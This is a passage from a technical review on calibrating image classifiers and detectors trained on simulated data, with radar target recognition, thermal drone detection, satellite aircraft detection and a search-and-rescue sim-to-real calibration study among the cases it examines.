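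The correction gets worse as the second classifier gets better at telling simulated images from measured ones. The two kinds of image may differ in background texture or noise that has nothing to do with the vehicle, and a strong classifier will use these differences to give nearly every simulated image a probability close to zero of being measured. Pampari and Ermon therefore estimate the weights from the features of an inner layer of the network, trained so that these features are similar for both kinds of image. *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift* (2017) analyses the effect of such a reduction. Describing the images with fewer numbers raises the effective sample size on average, but the weighted loss is then no longer an unbiased estimate of the loss on the measured images. The bias arises for the reason Tasche identified. Once information about the image is discarded,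 the relation between what remains and the class may differ between simulated and measured images, even if the relation was the same for the full image.

Dong and colleagues argue that large weights are unstable and that calibration does not require aligning the whole distribution of images. They instead train the network so that the expected accuracy at each confidence level is the same in both domains, and they compared this method with weighting on image benchmarks. The method avoids weights, but it still needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right, and that estimate comes from labelled source images. For a measured image of a tank beside a boulder, the estimate would be extrapolated from simulated images.

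Afrin and Shihab list four possible causes when weighting fails on measured images: the relationship between image and class may have changed, the simulated and measured images may not overlap, the estimated weights may be wrong, or the sample may be too small. The cause can't be identified from the failure alone. A developer could find out by labelling some measured images, and could then use the same images to fit the temperature directly.

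## Radar classifiers trained only on simulated images

Few radar experiments evaluate a classifier's confidence, so their evidence on calibration is indirect and comes from the classifier's accuracy and training method. The hardest case is K = 0, where K is the fraction of training images that are measured rather than simulated.

### The SAMPLE pairs

The public part of SAMPLE holds 1,345 pairs of images, one measured during the MSTAR collection and one simulated, each pair showing the same vehicle from the same direction. Five of the ten vehicles are Soviet designs, such as the T-72 tank, and five are American, such as the M1 tank and the M35 truck. Researchers usually train on the 806 simulated images in which the radar looks down at 14° to 16°, and test on the 539 measured images at 17°. The training set is small, with only 43 images of the BTR-70 personnel carrier.

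To isolate the effect of simulation, the SAMPLE team removed as many other differences between the simulated and measured images as it could. According to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, the team corrected errors in CAD models from the MSTAR programme, matched each model to a particular vehicle, identified by its serial number, and copied the radar's settings, the pixel spacing and the image-formation algorithm.

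Besides having simplified ground and undamaged vehicles, the simulated images rely on approximate physics, because an exact calculation would take too long. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) also found in *Soft Segmented Randomization* that the simulated backgrounds differ from the measured ones in average brightness and have weaker speckle, the grain that appears when echoes from many small reflectors interfere within one pixel. On the vehicles, some bright points appear in the same place in both images of a pair and others do not.

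SAMPLE's creators trained a network on the measured images and plotted the features it computed for measured and simulated images. For most vehicles, the two kinds of image formed adjacent but partly separate groups. If a second classifier can separate the two kinds as easily, the importance weights described earlier will be very uneven, even for this carefully matched dataset.

### Training changes that raised accuracy

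Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, trained networks on the 806 simulated images alone and tested them on measured ones. Because training involves chance, they repeated each setting 100 times. Ordinary training gave about 50% accuracy. Adding noise to the training images raised it to about 85%, dropout and label smoothing to about 92%, and ensembles of networks to more than 95%. Accuracy with ordinary training depended on the network, and was 64% for ResNet18, a common 18-layer image classifier. They did not measure calibration, but each of these changes can alter confidence as well as accuracy.

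Noise training adds a random number to every pixel each time the network processes an image. It stops the network from relying on faint background patterns that real speckle would hide. It also makes the training images harder to classify, which tends to reduce the differences between raw scores and so lower confidence. But the images in use don't have the added noise, so confidence may rise again. Only a test on measured images can show which effect is stronger.

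Dropout switches off a random share of the network's internal features at each training step, so the network learns to recognise a vehicle from several features. If a measured image lacks one of them, such as a corner echo that the simulator made too strong, the network can still classify the vehicle correctly from the others. Its confidence may then fall less sharply than in a network that relied on that echo alone.

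Label smoothing acts on confidence directly. Instead of a probability of 1 for the true class, the network has to learn a slightly lower one. With $C$ classes and a smoothing of $\varepsilon$, the targets are

$$q_{\mathrm{true}} = 1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{C}, \qquad q_{\mathrm{other}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{C}$$

For ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a common choice, the targets are 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the true class's raw score exceeds every other class's by $\ln(0.91/0.01) = 4.5$. A network that fits its training images perfectly will therefore have a confidence of about 0.91 on them, even though it classifies them all correctly.

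This could make a classifier look well calibrated by accident. Inkawhich and colleagues' single networks with label smoothing were right on about 91% to 92% of the measured images, so a confidence that stayed at 0.91 would have matched their accuracy. That match would depend on the smoothing setting and the difficulty of one test set, and would disappear on a harder set. Temperature scaling on simulated images would also remove it. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the top class's logit lead to 9.0 and raises confidence from 0.91 to 0.999, and if the classifier makes no errors on the simulated calibration images, fitting lowers the temperature even further.

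The same paper tested three other changes, including mixup and adversarial training. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, so the network learns to output, for example, 0.7 for tank and 0.3 for truck on a blend of 70% tank and 30% truck. This discourages high confidence on images that lie between two classes. Adversarial training slightly alters the pixels of each training image in the direction that raises the loss most, and usually leads to smaller differences between raw scores.

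The third, a cosine loss, is lowest when the network's output vector points in the direction of the true class. The vector's length does not affect the loss. If the outputs are the raw scores, training therefore does not fix their scale, and the confidence that softmax computes from them is largely arbitrary. With ten classes, a score of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest gives a confidence of 0.23, and multiplying all the scores by ten raises it to 0.9996 without changing the loss. Such a classifier needs recalibration before anyone can use its confidence, even on simulated images.

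An ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks. Suppose five networks are each 95% confident, three in "tank" and two in "truck". The average probability of a tank is 59%, well below each network's 95%. An ensemble can therefore become less confident on measured images, without needing measured labels, if its networks disagree more on those images than on simulated ones. If the networks all learned the same error from the simulator, they will agree on the wrong answer and confidence will stay high.

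### Brightness and background

Kim and colleagues looked to background brightness for the cause of the accuracy loss. Their method fits three bell curves to the distribution of pixel brightness in each simulated image. The two darker curves mostly cover ground and shadow, and the brightest mostly covers the vehicle. It then randomly changes the means of the darker curves by up to 60% and their widths by up to 40%, leaves the brightest curve unchanged, and adds noise to the image.

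Eight networks were each trained ten times on SAMPLE's simulated images and tested on the measured images at 17°. Noise alone and noise with a random change of contrast were also tried for comparison. The table gives the average accuracy for four of the networks. AConvNet and AM-CNN were designed for radar.

| Network | No change | Noise | Noise and contrast | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 40% | 64% | 84% | 88% |
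| ResNet18 | 52% | 62% | 90% | 95% |
| AConvNet | 56% | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| AM-CNN | 79% | 80% | 92% | 94% |

Changing the contrast added 28 points for ResNet18 without giving the network any new information about the vehicles, so much of the original loss came from its dependence on brightness. Noise alone helped ResNet18 much less than Inkawhich and colleagues' results would suggest, perhaps because the two teams prepared the images and trained the networks differently. Kim and colleagues chose the strength of the noise and of the brightness changes by comparing accuracies, apparently on measured images, which a developer with only simulated images could not do.

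With no change to the images, AConvNet's accuracy also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points over the ten runs. One network might be right on 43% of the measured images and another on 68%, although they differ only in the random part of their training. To be calibrated, the two would need average confidences 25 points apart, but their results on simulated images may not show this difference. With the full method, the standard deviation was less than 3 points.

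Measured MSTAR images contain clues that have little to do with the vehicles, such as overall brightness and the ground, and a network can learn to associate these with a vehicle type. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, point out that the standard MSTAR training and test sets show the same vehicles in the same places, so a network may recognise the background. A classifier trained on simulated images cannot learn these clues, so comparing it with one trained on MSTAR exaggerates the harm done by simulation. The MSTAR classifier's high confidence might also drop on images from another site.

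### Vehicles the classifier does not know

Inkawhich and colleagues came closest to testing confidence in an experiment with confusers, vehicles of types that were not in the training set. The classifier had to recognise from a measured image that the vehicle was unknown. One way is to reject every image whose confidence is below a threshold. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of a class, relative to the spread of the features:

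$$d_k(x) = \sqrt{\bigl(f(x)-\mu_k\bigr)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\bigl(f(x)-\mu_k\bigr)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of features the network computes for image $x$, $\mu_k$ is the average of that list over the training images of class $k$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary and depend on one another. If the distance to the nearest class is large, the image is rejected as unknown.

Both methods were scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image of a known vehicle scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen image of a confuser. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best classifier with K = 0 reached about 0.7, almost 0.2 less than a classifier trained on measured images.

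The difference between an AUROC of 0.7 and one of 0.9 is large in practice. If the scores of known vehicles and confusers followed bell curves of equal width, and an operator set the threshold to reject 90% of confusers, about 30% of known vehicles would pass at an AUROC of 0.7 and about 70% at 0.9.

A likely reason for the low score is that even a known vehicle is unfamiliar in a measured image to a network trained only on simulated ones. The class centres come from simulated images, so a measured image of a T-72 may lie far from the T-72 centre just because it is measured. The network's confidence may drop for the same reason, into the same range as for the confusers. Brightness and background clues in the measured training images could also explain part of the gap between the two classifiers.

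AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. It therefore does not measure whether answers given with 0.90 confidence are right 90% of the time. Confusers still affect calibration, because every confuser labeled as a known vehicle is an error. If a classifier is right on 90% of known vehicles at confidence 0.90, but one in five images at that confidence shows a confuser, only 72% of its answers are right. Recalibrating on simulated images of the known vehicles would not correct this overconfidence.

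### CAD models that do not match

Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux repeated Inkawhich and colleagues' experiments under conditions closer to real use. They objected to SAMPLE's matched CAD models and to its limited range of directions, from 10° to 80°, which leaves out exact front, side and rear views. SAMPLE's creators had also shifted each measured image to align the vehicle with its simulated counterpart, which they objected can't be done in the field because it requires knowing which vehicle the image shows.

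The first test kept SAMPLE's simulated training images but made the measured test set harder by undoing the shifts and adding images of other T-72s and BMP-2s with different equipment. The second test used training images from the MOCEM simulator, made with ready-made CAD models from the internet, and MSTAR test images taken from all directions. The table shows the accuracy of single ResNet18 networks, averaged over many training runs.

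| Training method | Original SAMPLE | Harder SAMPLE test | MOCEM images, MSTAR test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 34% | 24% |
| Label smoothing | 77% | 40% | 24% |
| Mixup | 80% | 39% | 21% |
| Cosine loss | 76% | 38% | 22% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | 40% | 27% |
| Noise and dropout | 88% | 47% | 21% |
| Noise, dropout and label smoothing | 91% | 48% | 20% |

The best method in the first column is the worst in the last. Part of the loss came from the vehicle's position in the image. When Camus and colleagues randomly shifted the MOCEM training images by up to five pixels, accuracy rose from 27% to 54% with adversarial training, but reached only 31% with the combination of noise, dropout and label smoothing.

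All the networks fit their simulated training images well, so the training results did not reveal the loss of accuracy on measured images. A network trained with label smoothing of 0.1 that fits its training images has a confidence of about 0.91 on them, whether its accuracy on measured images is 91%, 48% or 20%. Its confidence would probably fall somewhat on unfamiliar images, but at 20% accuracy it would have to fall by about 70 percentage points to be calibrated. The experiments did not record confidence, so the actual fall is unknown.

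Training on measured images does not fully solve the problem either. When Camus and colleagues trained a network on measured images, its average accuracy for the T-72 was 93% if the training and test images showed the same T-72 and 72% if they showed different ones. For the BMP-2, accuracy fell from 80% to 68%. Calibrating on measured images can therefore also give misleading results if all the images show the same vehicle.

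To make the classifier less dependent on details of the simulation, the team developed a training method later named ADASCA. On each pass through the training set, the method gives every image a new resolution, background brightness, thermal noise and vehicle position, and deletes some of the brightest points. It also uses adversarial training and a larger network, and averages predictions over ten networks and 20 shifted copies of each test image. Accuracy on MSTAR rose to 75%. Each kind of averaging added only about one percentage point, but averaging may matter more for confidence, because it lowers confidence when the networks or the shifted copies disagree.

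### Newer simulators

The same team has since raised accuracy further without matching its CAD models to the test vehicles. All results below come from classifiers trained only on simulated images and tested on measured MSTAR images.

| Year | Simulated training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | MOCEM | 75% |
| 2025 | MOCEM, with more finely sampled images | 81% |
| 2025 | Salsa | 86% |
| 2025 | MOCEM and Salsa together | 88% |
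| 2026 | Salsa, nine kinds of rough ground | 87% |

In the 2025 comparison, Camus and colleagues changed only the simulator, so the gap of nearly six points between MOCEM and Salsa comes from how each one finds and calculates echoes. They also report similar results on a second set of measured images, taken of other vehicles with another radar. Nobody involved in the simulation or training had seen these images, which makes it less likely that the method had become tuned to the MSTAR test set over years of work with it.

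Delhommé, Remusati and colleagues (2025) also started from MOCEM images in *Physics-inspired data augmentation for SAR ATR*. They varied the simulated signature itself by changing the parameters of its scattering centres, the points that dominate a vehicle's echo. Their classifier was almost 71% accurate on MSTAR. Other differences in training may explain the gap between this and the 81% in the table, so the two figures do not show which kind of variation works better.

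Even at 88% accuracy, the errors are unevenly spread. The classifier trained with both simulators recognised 99% of the D7 bulldozer images but only 76% of the T-72 images, and it labelled 20% of the T-72 images as the similar T-62. The MSTAR test set has 582 images of the T-72 and 273 of the T-62, so the classifier gave the label "T-62" to about 119 images of a T-72 and about 223 of a T-62. The label was therefore right at most 65% of the time, although the classifier found 82% of the T-62s. If it gave this label with the same confidence as the others, a single temperature would leave it overconfident on "T-62" and underconfident on easier types. When Camus and colleagues counted the two tanks as one class, accuracy rose to 92%, so the combined probability of "T-62 or T-72" may be more useful to an analyst than either probability alone.

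In the 2026 study, Camus and colleagues found that accuracy on MSTAR can depend considerably on the simulated ground, whose shape changes the echoes that bounce between it and the vehicle. Accuracy was 78% without these echoes, 79% with perfectly flat ground, and between 82% and 86% with rough ground, depending on its shape. SAMPLE's ground is flat overall but has a rough surface. Training on all nine rough grounds gave 86.5% for a single network and 87% for an average of five, so a developer doesn't have to know the right ground in advance.

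They also simulated a copy of the MSTAR test set, with the same 3,203 viewing angles and newly generated ground, and added adversarial noise to imitate the difference between simulated and measured images. The classifiers trained on all nine grounds classified 93.6% of these images correctly, compared with about 87% of the measured ones. A developer who recalibrated on this set would therefore aim for an average confidence nearly seven points too high, unless the classifiers were also less confident on measured images. This error is much smaller than the worst in the 2022 tests, but the developer would need measured images to know it was small.

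### Judging simulated images by a network's uncertainty

In *X-Fake*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual arrangement by training a network on measured images and using its uncertainty to judge simulated ones. If the network's uncertainty is high for a simulated image of a T-72, the image probably differs from the measured images in a way that affects recognition.

The network is Bayesian, which means that each weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number. To classify an image, the program draws a set of weights at random, computes the class probabilities, and repeats this $S$ times. A second version of the network gets its random draws from dropout that stays on during use. If $p_s$ is the probability of one class in draw $s$ and $\bar p$ is the average over all draws, the uncertainty for that class has two parts:

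$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s(1-p_s) \;+\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} (p_s-\bar p)^2 \;=\; \bar p\,(1-\bar p)$$

The aleatoric part of the total uncertainty is large when individual draws give probabilities near 0.5. The epistemic part is large when the probabilities differ between draws. If every draw gives 0.5, the aleatoric part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is 0. If half the draws give 1 and half give 0, these values are reversed. The second case suggests an image unlike those the network was trained on, but the total is the same in both cases because it depends only on the average probability. If that probability is badly calibrated, the total uncertainty is also wrong. Huang and colleagues add a term for the uncertainty in the network's estimate of the direction in which the vehicle points.

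To test the measure, they ranked simulated images by uncertainty, trained one classifier on the better half and another on the worse half, and compared their accuracy on measured images. The difference in accuracy was larger than when they ranked the images by any of eight standard measures of image quality. For some of the standard measures, the half rated worse produced the better classifier, which is further evidence that a realistic appearance is a poor guide to how useful an image is for training. The simulated images came from generative AI models trained on MSTAR, so the test does not show how well the ranking works for images calculated from CAD models.

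For SAMPLE, Huang and colleagues corrected the simulated images with a second, generative network, which changed each image as little as possible until the Bayesian network recognised the right vehicle and direction with low uncertainty. On measured images of the five vehicles that SAMPLE shares with the standard ten-type MSTAR set, a classifier was right 56% of the time when trained on the original simulated images, 85% to 86% when trained on the corrected ones, and 98% when trained on measured images. In a separate comparison, correction with the Bayesian network gave 88% accuracy and correction with an ordinary network gave 78%, so the Bayesian estimate seems to have helped.

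The corrected images contain information from measured images of the same vehicles, so a developer with no measured images (K = 0) could not get this gain. A developer with some measured images could also test calibration directly. Huang and colleagues did not compare the uncertainty with error rates on measured images, so their results support using it to select and correct training images, but not to set a classifier's confidence.

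## Infrared and camera images: what detection studies show and leave out

A radar illuminates its target, but a thermal infrared camera mainly records heat that the vehicle gives off. The simulator therefore has to calculate the temperature of each part of the vehicle, which depends on the weather over the past few hours and on whether the engine has been running. Much of the published work on these images, and on simulated overhead camera images, concerns detectors, which draw a box around each target they find and give the box a class and a confidence.

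### From surface temperature to infrared image

Upadhyay, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis*, start from the heat balance of a surface:

$$C\rho h\,\frac{dT}{dt} = Q_i + Q_{\mathrm{sun}} + Q_{\mathrm{env}} + Q_{\mathrm{conv}}$$

Here $T$ is the surface temperature, $C$ the material's specific heat capacity, $\rho$ its density and $h$ the depth to which heat penetrates. The terms on the right are the heat from an internal source such as the engine, from the sun, from the surroundings and from the air. They are negative where the surface loses heat. A 10 mm steel plate that absorbs 500 watts of sunlight per square metre and loses no heat warms by about 0.8 K a minute. Armour 100 mm thick warms a tenth as fast, so its temperature depends on hours of past weather.

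The temperature determines how much the surface radiates in the camera's wavelength band:

$$L(T) = \int_{\lambda_1}^{\lambda_2} \varepsilon(\lambda)\,\frac{c_1}{\lambda^5}\,\frac{1}{e^{c_2/(\lambda T)}-1}\,d\lambda$$

The emissivity $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of an ideal black surface's radiation that the material emits, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are physical constants. Near 300 K, a hull temperature 5 K too high raises the radiance by about 8% at a wavelength of 10 µm and by about 22% at 4 µm. The same temperature error therefore causes a larger relative error in radiance in mid-wave images (3–5 µm) than in long-wave ones (8–14 µm). An emissivity of 0.95 instead of 0.90 raises the radiance at 10 µm about as much as a temperature 3 K too high.

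Water vapour and carbon dioxide then absorb part of the radiation on its way to the camera, and the air adds some of its own. *A System for the Generation of Synthetic Wide Area Aerial Surveillance Imagery* (2018) lists the effects that the sensor model typically adds next: blur, darkening towards the edges, differences in gain and offset between pixels, and rounding to digital levels. *VisionSIM* (2026) also models the slow response of the heat-sensitive detector, which makes moving objects lag and smear in thermal video.

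### Errors in the heat pattern

A tank looks different in infrared after its engine has run for an hour than after the engine has been off all night. A simulator can produce both images, but the developer has to guess how often each will occur in the field. If the guessed share of cold engines is wrong, the classifier's confidence can be wrong even when its accuracy on each kind of image stays the same, as happened with the share of partly hidden vehicles in the earlier example.

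Sunlight warms one side of a vehicle's hull, and thick parts stay warm after the sun has moved. The ground also warms and cools, so a vehicle that stands out at one hour may match its background at another. d'Acremont, Fablet and colleagues (2019) point out in *CNN-Based Target Recognition and Identification for Infrared Imaging in Defense Systems* that cold, stationary vehicles blend into the background and that engine smoke can hide part of a target.

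They also tested how much the heat pattern matters for recognition, using mid-wave images of tanks, armoured cars and trucks. Their simplest simulated set had flat, uniform hot spots on the vehicles. For a better set, they modelled how heat spreads across each surface, and for the best one, they corrected the heat patterns using measured images and temperature measurements of real vehicles. All three sets included vehicles with engines on and off in several weather conditions. They trained six classifiers on each set and tested them on 40,000 measured images.

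All six networks identified vehicles better with each improvement. The identification score of the team's own small network rose by 6.2% with the heat-flow model and by 14.7% with the corrected patterns, both over the simplest set. Part of the 6.2% may come from the heat-flow set having more images and two extra vehicle types. The corrected set used the same scenes and vehicles as the heat-flow set, so the further gain is better evidence that accurate temperatures help. But the correction required access to real vehicles, which a developer working on a foreign tank may not have.

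### Drones in thermal images

Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, trained detectors to find small drones in long-wave infrared images taken from the ground. An AI model described 1,751 photographs from the web, and an image generator turned the descriptions into backgrounds that looked like infrared images. The team kept 1,362 of these. In the 3D program Blender, they placed up to three quadcopters in front of a background and gave each a random brightness, higher where the background was dark. They then added noise and blur to some of the images. They did not calculate temperatures at any step. The final 20,000 images contain 29,945 drones of three DJI models.

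The test set had 3,000 measured images from four public datasets. Each image showed one drone, and the drones were largely the same three models as in the simulated set. For training, the team also had 100 measured images from other recordings, selected from 2,700 for variety. It compared five training mixes, two of which included pictures of birds because birds resemble drones in size and outline. All detectors started from weights trained on ordinary photographs.

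The table gives mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector ranks correct boxes above false ones. A box is correct if its overlap with the true box meets a threshold, and the scores here are averaged over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

| Detector | Simulated | Simulated + bird photos | 100 measured | Simulated, then 100 measured | Simulated + bird photos, then 100 measured + 100 infrared birds |
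|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv13 nano | 0.409 | 0.518 | 0.567 | 0.610 | 0.604 |
| YOLOv13 small | 0.378 | 0.442 | 0.577 | 0.612 | 0.634 |
| YOLOv13 large | 0.382 | 0.451 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.615 |
| YOLOv13 extra-large | 0.386 | 0.430 | 0.616 | 0.637 | 0.622 |
| RF-DETR nano | 0.437 | 0.495 | 0.620 | 0.649 | 0.651 |
| RF-DETR small | 0.474 | 0.538 | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.692 |
| RF-DETR medium | 0.467 | 0.501 | 0.663 | 0.705 | 0.719 |
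| RF-DETR large | 0.463 | 0.522 | 0.698 | 0.713 | 0.723 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.287 | 0.331 | 0.012 | 0.364 | 0.290 |

Every YOLOv13 and RF-DETR detector scored higher when trained on 100 measured images than on 20,000 simulated ones. Training on the simulated images before the measured ones raised scores by another 0.015 to 0.063. Liiv and colleagues trained each combination of detector and training data only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also seem to have used the 3,000 test images to choose the best training epoch for YOLOv13 and RF-DETR, so those detectors' scores may be somewhat too high.

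Much of the loss from simulated training came from badly placed boxes. When an overlap of 0.50 is enough to count as a correct detection, the large RF-DETR scored 0.880 after simulated training and 0.972 after training on the 100 measured images, a much smaller gap than in the table. Adding the bird photographs to simulated training raised all the scores in the table, but it lowered every RF-DETR detector's score at an overlap of 0.50. The test set contained no birds and no images without a drone, so the scores don't measure how often the detectors would report a drone when there is only a bird or an empty sky.

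Liiv and colleagues also compared the simulated images with the measured ones. Measured drones had uneven heat and sharp internal edges, while simulated drones looked like uniform silhouettes. The median variance of the brightness gradients was nearly five times as high for the measured drones. The contrast between drone and background also varied much more in the measured images. The simulated backgrounds, however, had far more variety and fine detail than the measured ones, where ground, buildings and plants of similar temperature look alike.

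The simulation also left out the cameras' automatic gain control, which was another source of mismatch. Gain control compresses the sensor's readings, typically from 14 bits per pixel to 8, and adjusts the compression to each scene, so the same temperature can appear as different shades of grey. Cameras apply it differently, and the measured sets also differed from one another. On a measure of the distance between brightness distributions, the simulated images were 29.9 from the test images, and the measured training images were 18.8 from them. Confidence calibrated on one thermal camera may therefore be wrong on another, even when all the images are measured.

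### Images from drones and satellites

A developer can make infrared-like images by converting colour photographs instead of calculating heat. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) did this for vehicles seen from drones in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*. They started with measured infrared training images from three datasets, added training images from one of two further datasets, Kust4K or VTUAV, and tested the detectors on measured infrared images from that same dataset. VTUAV was filmed from much lower and differed more from the original training images. The scores are mAP on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over three runs.

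| Added training images | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour photographs | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| The same photographs in greyscale | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Converted to infrared by an AI model | 60.0 | 37.3 |
| Greyscale and converted images | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Measured infrared images | 67.5 | 52.3 |

On Kust4K, adding plain greyscale photographs to the training set improved detection scores about half as much as adding measured infrared images. Converting the photographs to infrared with an AI model added less than a point. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing the detector the right roads, viewing angles and vehicle sizes. Eker and colleagues note that a colour photograph does not show engine heat or how the scene warmed and cooled earlier, so the AI model can only reproduce heat patterns from its own training images. Another AI model moved some vehicles during conversion,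 so the labelled boxes no longer fitted them, and the scores fell below those with no added images.

An older result from satellite photographs is often relevant when developers consider adding a few measured images. In *RarePlanes*, Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues (2020) combined 253 measured satellite scenes, containing about 14,700 aircraft, with 50,000 game-engine images of simulated airports. They tested all detectors on measured images. The table shows mAP for one of their two networks, Faster R-CNN, averaged over five runs.

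| Task | Measured | Simulated | Simulated, then about 10% of the measured images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find aircraft | 73.3 | 54.9 | 69.2 |
| Find civil aircraft and name their size class | 68.2 | 35.9 | 63.1 |

In tests by Shermeyer and colleagues, training on simulated instead of measured images lowered mAP by 18 points when the detector only had to find aircraft, and by 32 points when it also had to tell small, medium and large ones apart. The detectors trained on simulated images sometimes labelled snow patches, ground markings and airport vehicles as aircraft. Also training them on a tenth of the measured images removed some of these false alarms and recovered most of the lost mAP. That tenth contained at most about 1,500 labelled aircraft, compared with more than half a million in the simulated images. But Shermeyer and colleagues did not train a detector on that tenth alone, so their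 results don't show how much the simulated images contributed. Liiv and colleagues did make this comparison, and found that for most detectors, training on 100 measured images alone came close to the result of training on measured and simulated images together.

### Why average precision does not measure calibration

None of these four studies reports ECE, log loss, the Brier score or a reliability diagram. The three detection studies rely on average precision, which is calculated separately for each class. Sort all the boxes of the class by confidence, from highest to lowest. Let $P_k$ be the share of correct boxes among the top $k$, and $R_k$ the share of all true targets that those boxes have found. Then

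$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_{k} (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

and mAP is the mean over classes and, in the strict version, over the ten overlap requirements. As with AUROC, only the order of the scores matters. Squaring every confidence therefore leaves average precision the same, as long as the developer adjusts any minimum confidence for keeping a box in the same way.

Squaring a detector's confidence scores can ruin its calibration without changing its average precision. Suppose a detector gives 100 boxes a confidence of 0.80 and 80 of them are correct. Squaring lowers the confidence to 0.64, and squaring again lowers it to 0.41, but 80 of the boxes are still correct.

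A detector's mAP does not show whether temperature scaling has improved its calibration. If the detector has a single class and its confidence is $\sigma(z)$, temperature scaling keeps the order of the boxes, so even a perfect recalibration would not change mAP. With several classes and a softmax, each confidence also depends on the scores of the other classes, so a new temperature can reorder boxes from different images and change mAP, whether or not it improves calibration.

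The strict version of mAP also combines ten definitions of a correct detection, each requiring a different overlap between the predicted box and the true one. A box with an overlap of 0.60 is correct if the requirement is 0.50 and wrong if it is 0.75, but its confidence is the same in both cases. A calibration test for detectors therefore needs a stated overlap requirement. It also has to account for targets that get no box, and therefore no confidence, so some tests include emission coverage, the share of an image to which the model assigns any label.

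### An alarm threshold chosen on simulated images

A deployed detector usually raises an alarm when its confidence exceeds a fixed threshold, and average precision doesn't help to choose that threshold. Liiv and colleagues also report precision and recall, but they give the confidence threshold as 0.001, which is far too low for an operator who has to respond to every alarm.

Take an invented detector tested on 100 simulated and 100 measured targets. Each set also produces ten false boxes. On the measured images, every confidence is the square of the corresponding one on the simulated images:

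| Boxes | Confidence, simulated | Confidence, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 60 targets | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 35 targets | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 false boxes | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 5 targets | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The detections rank in the same order on both sets of images, so average precision is about 0.995 on each. The developer accepts a miss rate of 5% and sets the threshold at 0.70. At that threshold, the detector misses five targets and raises ten false alarms on the simulated images, but misses 40 targets and raises no false alarms on the measured ones. An operator who sees only the alarms might therefore think the detector was working better than expected.

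A threshold of 0.49 would restore the original miss rate, but the developer needs labelled measured images to find that value. One new threshold is enough here only because every confidence changed by the same rule. If confidence falls more for vehicles with cold engines than for those with warm ones, a threshold that misses 5% of targets overall will miss more than 5% of the vehicles with cold engines.

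## Direct tests: calibration fitted in simulation and scored on real images

In a direct test, researchers fit a recalibration on labelled simulated images, then compare confidence with accuracy on labelled real images without refitting. Few published experiments do this. The most detailed is in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026). Here SAR stands for search and rescue, and the images are ordinary colour pictures.

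### A disaster arena and its rendered copy

The experiment used 1,240 images of an arena built to resemble a disaster site. The robot simulator IsaacSim rendered 505 of them from a 3D model, and the other 735 are photographs of a physical copy of the same scene.

| Images | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 349 | 104 | 52 |
| Real | 519 | 144 | 72 |

Argüello Ron and colleagues fitted each correction on the 104 simulated validation images and applied it unchanged to both test sets. They used two already trained models from the software of a four-legged rescue robot, so the experiment tests the correction but provides little evidence about the effect of training on simulated images alone.

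One model is a terrain classifier built as a Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network. It takes a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and returns probabilities for ground, grass, gravel, wood and background. The network's units compete within groups, and one unit in each group ends up with most of the activity, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. The test counted only patches in which one terrain type fills at least 80% of the area, which left 8,058 simulated and 11,413 real patches.

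The other model, a segmenter called YOLOv8m-seg, outlines regions of an image and gives each region one of nine classes, such as concrete, grass or victim. Pixels outside the outlines get no label.

The table shows the ECE of both models before and after each correction.

| Correction | Terrain classifier, simulated | Terrain classifier, real | Segmenter, simulated | Segmenter, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
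| None | 0.385 | 0.403 | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.201 | 0.642 |
| Platt scaling | 0.046 | 0.073 | 0.301 | 0.245 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.044 | 0.071 | 0.301 | 0.248 |

### Why the correction worked for the terrain classifier

Without a correction, the terrain classifier was right on 60.4% of the simulated patches and 58.1% of the real ones. It was overconfident throughout, so its average confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE), or about 0.99 on simulated patches and 0.98 on real ones.

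ECE was 0.018 higher on the real patches, but this difference may be due to chance. Argüello Ron and colleagues resampled the test patches 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. When they resampled individual patches, the 95% interval ran from 0.005 to 0.032. But patches from the same image share light and texture, so they are not independent. When they resampled whole images instead, the interval was wider, from −0.022 to 0.059, and included zero.

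The corrections fitted in simulation also worked on real patches because, in both domains, nearly all confidence scores were close to 1 and about 60% of those predictions were correct. Lowering these scores to around 0.6 therefore suits both simulated and real patches, so the condition for transfer holds approximately. Isotonic regression reduced ECE on real patches by 82%, from 0.403 to 0.071.

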